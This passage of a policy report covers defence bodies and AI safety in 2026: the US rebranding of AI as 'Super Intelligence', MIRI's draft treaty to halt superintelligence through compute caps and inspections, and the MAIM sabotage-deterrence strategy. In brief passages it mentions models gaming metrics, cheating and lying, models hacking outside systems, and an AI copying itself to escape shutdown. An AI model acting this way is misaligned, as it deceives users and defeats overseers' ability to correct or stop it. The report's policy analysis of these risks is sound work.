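# Defence organisations and the AI safety community: options for superintelligence and ways to cooperate with AI developers

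## What superintelligence means here, and who the parties are

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to. The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and campaigners, has worked since the early 2000s on what could go wrong if they succeed and what to do about it. Some of its proposals need armed forces, intelligence services or defence ministries to carry them out, because the work would include tasks such as watching a rival's data centres or guarding the files that make up a model against theft. Defence organisations also buy AI from the private sector and want more of it.

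These groups do not always mean the same things by the same words, and since September 2026 the US government has made that worse.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is commonly defined as intelligence that surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field", in the words of Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A system would meet this definition if it could plan a campaign better than any general staff, write better software than the best engineers, and outperform the best people in nearly every other kind of intellectual work. A chess program that can beat every living player would not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence would surpass people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written of systems a thousand times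 smarter than people, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, such as a system that could take any desk job in a defence ministry, from payroll to procurement law, and learn it about as fast as a good recruit.

Politicians do not always distinguish superintelligence from AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is roughly AGI, so the ban would apply a good deal earlier than its title suggests. The definition also covers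 any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performs on other tasks.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a logistics officer tells a model to reduce the number of late deliveries, and the model changes the due dates in the database. Fewer deliveries are now recorded as late, but the officer wanted the lorries to arrive sooner. An aligned model would have found a faster route or reported that it could not.

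Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The standard worry is that operators order a shutdown and find that the system has already copied itself onto machines they cannot locate. Misbehaviour alone does not meet the definition. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems, months after executives dismissed internal safety warnings. That is alarming and points to a failure of alignment or containment, but it would be loss of control only if OpenAI could not stop the models.

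Almost any attempt to limit AI also involves compute (the chips and processing power developers use to train and run models) and verification (how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement).

As of December 2026, AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, pursuing tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, they write most of the code at the leading developers, and they do a growing share of the research that goes into their own successors. If AI did all of that research, each generation would build a better one. Many researchers expect this process, called recursive self-improvement, to lead to superintelligence. AI is already superhuman at some tasks, but no system yet greatly exceeds people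 at nearly everything. The strongest models on sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind. Methods for aligning and monitoring all of these models remain imperfect.

### How "super intelligence" became the official word for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House (2026) published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the change applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations,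 contracts and grants keep the old terms.

Trump tried out the name "super intelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly, then put it to his followers on Truth Social, where about 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured it over "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found no other consultation cited in the order. The White House also justified the change by saying that today's systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the phrase "artificial intelligence" came into use in the 1950s.

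The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as AI, so the term does not mark a new level of capability. The legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on the national AI initiative, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. That includes both a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk, and OpenAI's most capable model.

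The definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until the end of November, to draft legislative language for Congress. On 6 December, Giella still defined the term using the old statutory wording.

The Pentagon adopted the term on 13 November, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supplies AI tools to the armed forces, the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, preserved in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as being to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". The term here refers to software the office was already running, not to superintelligence as researchers use the word. Existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue without interruption, and the Pentagon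 presented the change as one of name, not mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent (2026) writes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not represent a technological milestone.

US government bodies still use the term inconsistently. The Treasury and the State Department are among those that now have chief SI officers, as Military AI noted. But when the Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their names, by Giella's count. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same, except when discussing a model at or near the high bar that "superintelligence"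 used to imply.

This ambiguity could do real damage where defence and AI safety meet. A foreign analyst who reads that the United States wants an "SI-First" military has to know whether "SI" has the government's meaning or the researchers'. If Congress ever adopted both the official term and the Sanders-Casar ban, American law would use nearly the same word for software as ordinary as a spam filter and for a machine able to overthrow the government. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence", written as one word, in the researchers' sense, and uses the government's version only in official names and quotations.

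### Defence organisations and frontier developers

A defence organisation is a defence ministry, an armed force, a defence research agency or one of the intelligence services that work with them. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Office is the obvious point of contact for proposals about AI. It manages the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the private company Palantir Technologies for command and control and for combining intelligence from many sources. Vincent describes a surge in the platform's use across the services this year. The intelligence side has also become more important. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

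These bodies want AI to give them an advantage over adversaries, or in Stanley's phrase, "decisive military superiority across every domain". That goal leaves room for caution, since no commander wants a weapon that does not work as instructed, but the safety community starts from a different concern. Researchers have surveyed defence practitioners about whether they share that community's fear of losing control.

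Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The most important American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and all five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge of self-regulation, on the day of the renaming order. They differ from the usual defence contractors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Companies of that size have plenty of other customers, which gives them some freedom to refuse a ministry's terms. They also control the unreleased models, employ the people who understand them, and set the usage policies that govern what customers may do with a model, none of which a ministry can easily replace.

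### The AI safety community, and whether the developers belong to it

The AI safety community is an informal group of people who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Some work at independent institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early research group on the subject, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which combines research with advocacy. Others campaign to persuade the public and legislators; the best-known campaign group is probably the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark chairs. Safety teams at the frontier developers test models and try to align them, and have the great advantage of access to those models.

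A few funders pay for much of the work outside the companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Another is Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. Both men also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which was an ordinary thing for AI safety donors to do at the time.

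On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Tegmark both signed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has given two accounts of its role. Its press release that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that CAIS had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures.

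That number is a poor measure of opinion inside the safety community, because many who signed do not belong to it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, named two such signatories: Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" became a leading advocate of building AI faster. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign because they believe Anthropic exploits fear. Soares presumably signed for the opposite reason. The list does show that the heads of some of the community's central organisations will now publicly class Anthropic with its rivals.

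Anthropic's defenders argue that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better for people who take the danger seriously to be at the front, where they can study the most capable models and have some influence on the rest of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is by Basu's account the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and the company warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Critics reply that even a careful competitor makes the others hurry, and that the lost time may do more harm than its safety research can make up for. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, and whose letter Fortune (2026) reported, partly agreed with the defenders. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the risks well but were still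 "locked in a race to get there first".

The dispute depends on how fast and how carefully the other developers would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody has a good way to measure. A defence ministry cannot consult "the AI safety community" by signing a contract with a developer, because Soares and Tegmark would deny that the developer speaks for them. If it consults only the independent institutes, it misses most of the people who have worked hands-on with the strongest models. In this report, company safety teams count as part of the community and the companies that employ them count as frontier developers, so some people belong to both parties.

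### What makes an option actionable

Many proposals about superintelligence are little more than wishes. An actionable option is a step that a named body could take with powers that it has or that a legislature could give it. Four questions distinguish actionable options from wishes: who acts, under what legal power, what event triggers the action, and how anyone could tell afterwards whether it had worked.

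The renaming order is a good example because it meets all four criteria. The actors are the executive agencies, with Kratsios responsible for the new definition. The power is the president's authority over the executive branch, which doesn't extend to statutes, so only Congress can change the definition in law. The trigger was the signing of the order on a known date. Anyone can check compliance by counting how often a department still writes "AI" online, as Giella did. But the order makes nobody safer, so meeting the criteria shows only that a measure is definite enough to argue about, not that it is good.

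*The MisAnthropic Statement* does badly by the same standard. It ends by declaring that "we must reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, without specifying who would do so or how. That is no fault in a public protest, but it leaves an official who agrees with the whole statement with no specific action to take.

The hardest part of a proposal to get right tends to be its trigger, the condition that puts it into effect. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency ban outright any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Someone has to measure that performance, and if they do so only after training, the banned system already exists. A useful trigger has to be something an outsider can observe while there is still time to act, such as a purchase of chips or the start of a very large training run.

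A proposal that depends on the Super Intelligence Office needs an official who will answer for it. Since the renaming, the office's leadership page has listed two people, Stanley and the deputy, Andy Mapes, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell Vincent who now directs Maven. Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, objected that who runs such a programme "isn't a minor detail".

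This report next applies these questions to four proposals: halting superintelligence by international agreement, deterring rivals from pursuing it by threatening sabotage, developing it before rivals do, and preparing for several outcomes without relying on any one of them. It then covers the argument that defence organisations should have no part in AI safety.

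## The case for halting superintelligence by international agreement

The most ambitious of the four proposals is for states to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere at once, and to allow it again only when someone knows how to do it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty to limit training compute worldwide, borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a much fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out the articles of an agreement led by the United States and China, with commentary on each article and notes on historical precedents.

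### The argument

The case for a halt begins with the claim that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence do what people want. An automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved even much easier versions of the problem. Users still talk models into producing forbidden material, and models still cheat at tasks and lie to their users. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has since taken a similar view. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham, in a letter of 29 November 2026, that nobody knows how to make a model reliably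 do what its developers want. They also saw no reliable evidence that present techniques can keep more capable systems safe. That is a narrower claim than a forecast of catastrophe, because a lack of evidence that systems are safe does not show how dangerous they are.

Experts disagree widely about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The case for the draft agreement requires a much lower probability. The draft uses 10%, and cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. It also notes that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million can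 reasonably reject the argument.

The second premise is that a single failure could be permanent. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and humanity survived. If a superintelligence took control away from people, nobody could correct the mistake. So a halt has to come before anyone trains a system that could do this, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Proponents of a halt give the same reasons for not waiting to pause later.

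Competition is another reason for an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. The heads of several developers say they are stuck in much the same way. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026). Amodei's plan combined permanent independent evaluators inside the companies with shared safety standards and international cooperation (Helsinki Times, *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO*, 2026).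 But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). A company that slowed down while they did not would lose customers and have little effect on the overall pace of development.

Supporters of a halt therefore conclude that states must stop together. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point on 16 September, warning that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

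The case for a long halt also depends on there being no less demanding option that would work. The strongest alternative is a short pause during which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers became far more cautious than they are, but they worry that any system capable enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous. They also grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They still plan for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end a long halt early.

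### What the draft agreement would ban

Member states would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for that directly, so the draft includes a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

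The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. A separate limit on chips is measured in units of the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

| Limit | What it covers | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Training a new model | Banned |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
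| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| 16 H100s or equivalent | Chips in one place or networked together | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which is more than even the highest ceiling allows. Developers therefore could not legally repeat what a second-tier laboratory had already done before the draft came out. People could keep using existing models, including those already free to download, which no treaty could recall. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making these models much stronger.

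A person with the largest unmonitored cluster the draft allows, 16 H100s, could cross the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would have to run the chips for two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. These times assume that the chips run at half their theoretical speed in the low-precision arithmetic that suits training, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would hardly affect hobbyists.

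Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because an inspector can measure it in advance. They call their numerical limits guesses.

### Finding the chips and limiting the research

A ban on large training runs cannot be enforced if nobody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility, then update its register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would keep their property but might have to ship it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

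New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its data centre. The authors acknowledge that China complicates this by building up its own supply chain.

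Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. Running a finished model takes much less communication between chips than training a new one, so connecting the machines with slow cables would allow them to run models but largely prevent training. Inspectors would also use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work. By the estimate the paper adopts, chips that could securely report their own use are probably two to five years away. Until then, people have to be on site, and operators must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

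The most contentious part of the proposal is its limit on research. States would restrict work on better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. By the proposal's estimate, the top AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The proposal acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Its main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

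### What armed forces and intelligence services would do

Intelligence agencies would first have to find the data centres. Those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Over most of the range between the legal limit of 16 and the size that satellites can spot, police, customs officers, auditors of sales records and informants would have to do the searching.

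States would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, in language taken from the US-Soviet missile treaties. The United States and China would also each verify compliance themselves, using their existing intelligence services, and would receive everything the agreement's technical staff collected, so neither would have to trust an international agency to interpret the evidence.

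If someone produced credible evidence of a hidden site, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Host governments would presumably have to protect the inspectors, which could be a military task in a country that had lost control of part of its territory. States would also have to give whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage.

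Defence ministries would be inspected too, since military and intelligence data centres can easily exceed the threshold of 16 H100s. The draft agreement allows them more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Military leaders might still find that hard to accept, and other states might ask why the most secretive sites are inspected less strictly than the rest.

Armed force would be a last resort. Governments would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council if credible evidence showed that a state or group was working on superintelligence. After that, any member state could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the hardware. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to treat a measured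 strike as aggression. The proposal's precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and US air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that the target would not retaliate, and a country outside the agreement would have made no commitments under it. The legal basis is also shaky because it rests on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many lawyers limit to an actual or imminent armed attack.

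The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and must approve every surprise inspection. Under the draft's wording, either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, for example in Nevada or Guizhou. Each would still learn something from the other's veto and have its own spies. But enforcement between these two would ultimately depend on the fear of unilateral action. This is close to the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence by threat of sabotage.

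### Whether the draft is actionable

The draft does well at specifying who would act. It names the founding states, a Council, a Coalition Technical Body with a director-general, and a domestic agency in each country to police research. None of the new bodies exists, but governments have created similar ones before. The draft models much of the proposed system on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

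Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it could pass a similar law for an agreement on superintelligence. The government could also take private chips for public use if it paid for them. However, a treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the research limits would raise the same unresolved constitutional question as the nuclear secrecy rule.

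The agreement's triggers for action are good because an outsider can in principle observe a cluster of 17 H100s or a planned run of 10²² FLOP while there is still time to act. The Sanders-Casar bill lacks triggers like these. However, no observable event brings the agreement itself into force. It begins when the leaders of the United States and China become frightened enough to negotiate, and nobody can say what would frighten them that much.

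It would be partly possible to tell whether the agreement had worked. Inspectors can count chips, and the technical body would test the models that people trained legally. If training runs of the same size began to produce much more capable models, the body would know that research was continuing despite the agreement. But both checks might miss a small group working on an entirely different method with ordinary computers.

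The proposed halt has no fixed end date, so a government that joined would not know how long the limits would last. The suggested conditions for ending it are an alignment field with a years-long record of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

### Cheating, better algorithms and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues do not claim that verification would catch every violation, but they think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a project with many researchers and chips. They also think informants would help, because people inside a secret programme may be afraid of what it is building. They reject voluntary declarations because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They accept that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement to race against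 it.

Open withdrawal may be a bigger problem than secret violations. The proposed agreement would keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and would rely on monitoring and possible caps on chip production. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to sign, but also easier to leave, because a state that withdrew could start training almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that delay to a decade or more.

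Better algorithms would erode the limits even if everyone obeyed them. On the historical trend, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. In a little over four years it would fall by a factor of 100, which is the gap between the reporting threshold and the ban. A week's training on 16 H100s would then produce what takes two years on them today. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and the proposal treats monitoring those as neither feasible nor desirable, so it restricts research as well as chips. By the same trend, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling can already achieve roughly what took 3 × 10²⁴ when the proposal was written a year ago. The director-general could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved.

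Another of the draft's assumptions has become outdated faster. The draft concentrates on training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate that research, an agreement would also have to police their use, by more invasive means. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. If that figure means what it appears to, an agreement signed now would need to monitor everyday use much more closely than the draft proposed, and would intrude more on privacy.

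That strengthens the objection about power. Officials would track chips, question scientists and inspect private data centres, and two governments would hold vetoes over a technology everyone uses. The paper argues that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. It proposes narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. But someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger that may never come, and none of the draft's safeguards addresses that objection.

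### Whether governments want it

In 2025 the authors judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expected that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and proposed working towards a halt in stages, from transparency and confidence-building measures to the full limits.

Public campaigns had already begun. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to back the agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". With under a month left, they have not done so. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, went further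 by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ...", along with strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it by the end of 2025, including Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In July 2026 employees in the AI industry published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei used nearly the same phrase. Signing a letter takes little effort, so these campaigns are better evidence of worry than of willingness to make the sacrifices a halt would require.

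In the autumn of 2026, governments moved towards something milder than a halt. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which had the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders wanted mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Two days later, Altman told a Security Council meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The British institute has since found no such evidence for systems more capable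 than today's, so enforcing Altman's condition would amount to a halt. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that week's speeches, welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. Signatories promised common methods of evaluation and faster warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training,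 but the text names no event that would require them to use one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA, which had helped to organise the Red Lines call, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The Dutch text includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits the word.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up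 guardrails for AI* (2026). Only states can adopt such a framework.

Burnham's plan has a firmer timetable. On 30 November he said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, which makes it a better venue than Paris was. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both countries' support.

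None of these government proposals would limit compute or stop anyone from training a larger model. At most they resemble the first stage of the MIRI plan. Incident reports and shared tests could give leaders evidence that frightens them into going further, and they would then have inspectors who had already learned to evaluate models together. But the same measures could also let governments feel that they had dealt with the problem. Scher and colleagues predicted that understanding the risks would produce the will to stop. In the year since, the warnings have become much louder, but the governments that responded have asked only for testing and disclosure.

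## The case for deterring rivals by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not need a signed agreement, unlike the halt that MIRI drafted, which cannot begin until the United States and China both sign it. MAIM's proponents expect that when one state seems close to controlling a superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat will deter states from seeking such control. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They wrote for national security officials and borrowed the vocabulary of nuclear deterrence.

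### What *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes

The strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means keeping up in AI, partly by making chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US armed forces, is one of the proposal's main critics. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he interprets competitiveness as making sure that nobody else reaches superintelligence first, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule against racing. Both his paper and the proposal treat the third part, deterrence, as the one the whole strategy depends on.

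A state would deter its rival through escalating responses. It would begin by spying on the rival's AI projects. If it found a dangerous one, it would move to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the rival a chance to back down before anyone is killed.

Fully automated AI research, which would start recursive self-improvement, is the activity most likely to provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this process an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They think it is the most plausible route to dominance, and also a plausible way to lose control of a superintelligence.

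Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that mutual threats of sabotage could lead to war, and they propose measures to reduce that risk. States would tell each other what they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people and not look like the start of a wider war. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that a rival felt it had to act at once. Later they would add inspections and chips that report their own location, so that states would not have to rely on spies alone.

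### A forecast and a piece of advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims that critics have often conflated, as Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The first is a forecast that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone approves. The second is advice that governments should strengthen this pattern, because slow development on both sides under mutual threat is the safest route they are likely to get. The advice could be wrong even if the forecast is right, because official threats wouldn't necessarily make states' attacks on each other's data centres rarer.

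So far there is little sign of the forecast coming true. In April 2025 David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, asked why there were no visible threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls on chips. His essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, gives his own view, not the institute's. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A leader who expected winning to bring an attack on his data centres would not talk that way. Public silence is weak evidence that sabotage isn't happening, because it could be covert, but a threat deters only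 people who know about it.

### Whether a rival's superintelligence is a mortal threat

Delaney restates the forecast as three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He notes that the roles could be reversed, and that because Russia cannot compete in AI, it might have more reason than China to turn to sabotage. His first claim is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this claim about a 70% chance of being true.

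Rivals would fear how fast a lead could grow. Once AI does the research, a country that began a few months ahead might field new weapons faster than rivals could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might even overcome nuclear deterrence. American promises of restraint would offer little reassurance, because nobody could enforce them afterwards. And if the Americans lost control of their superintelligence, China would suffer along with everyone else.

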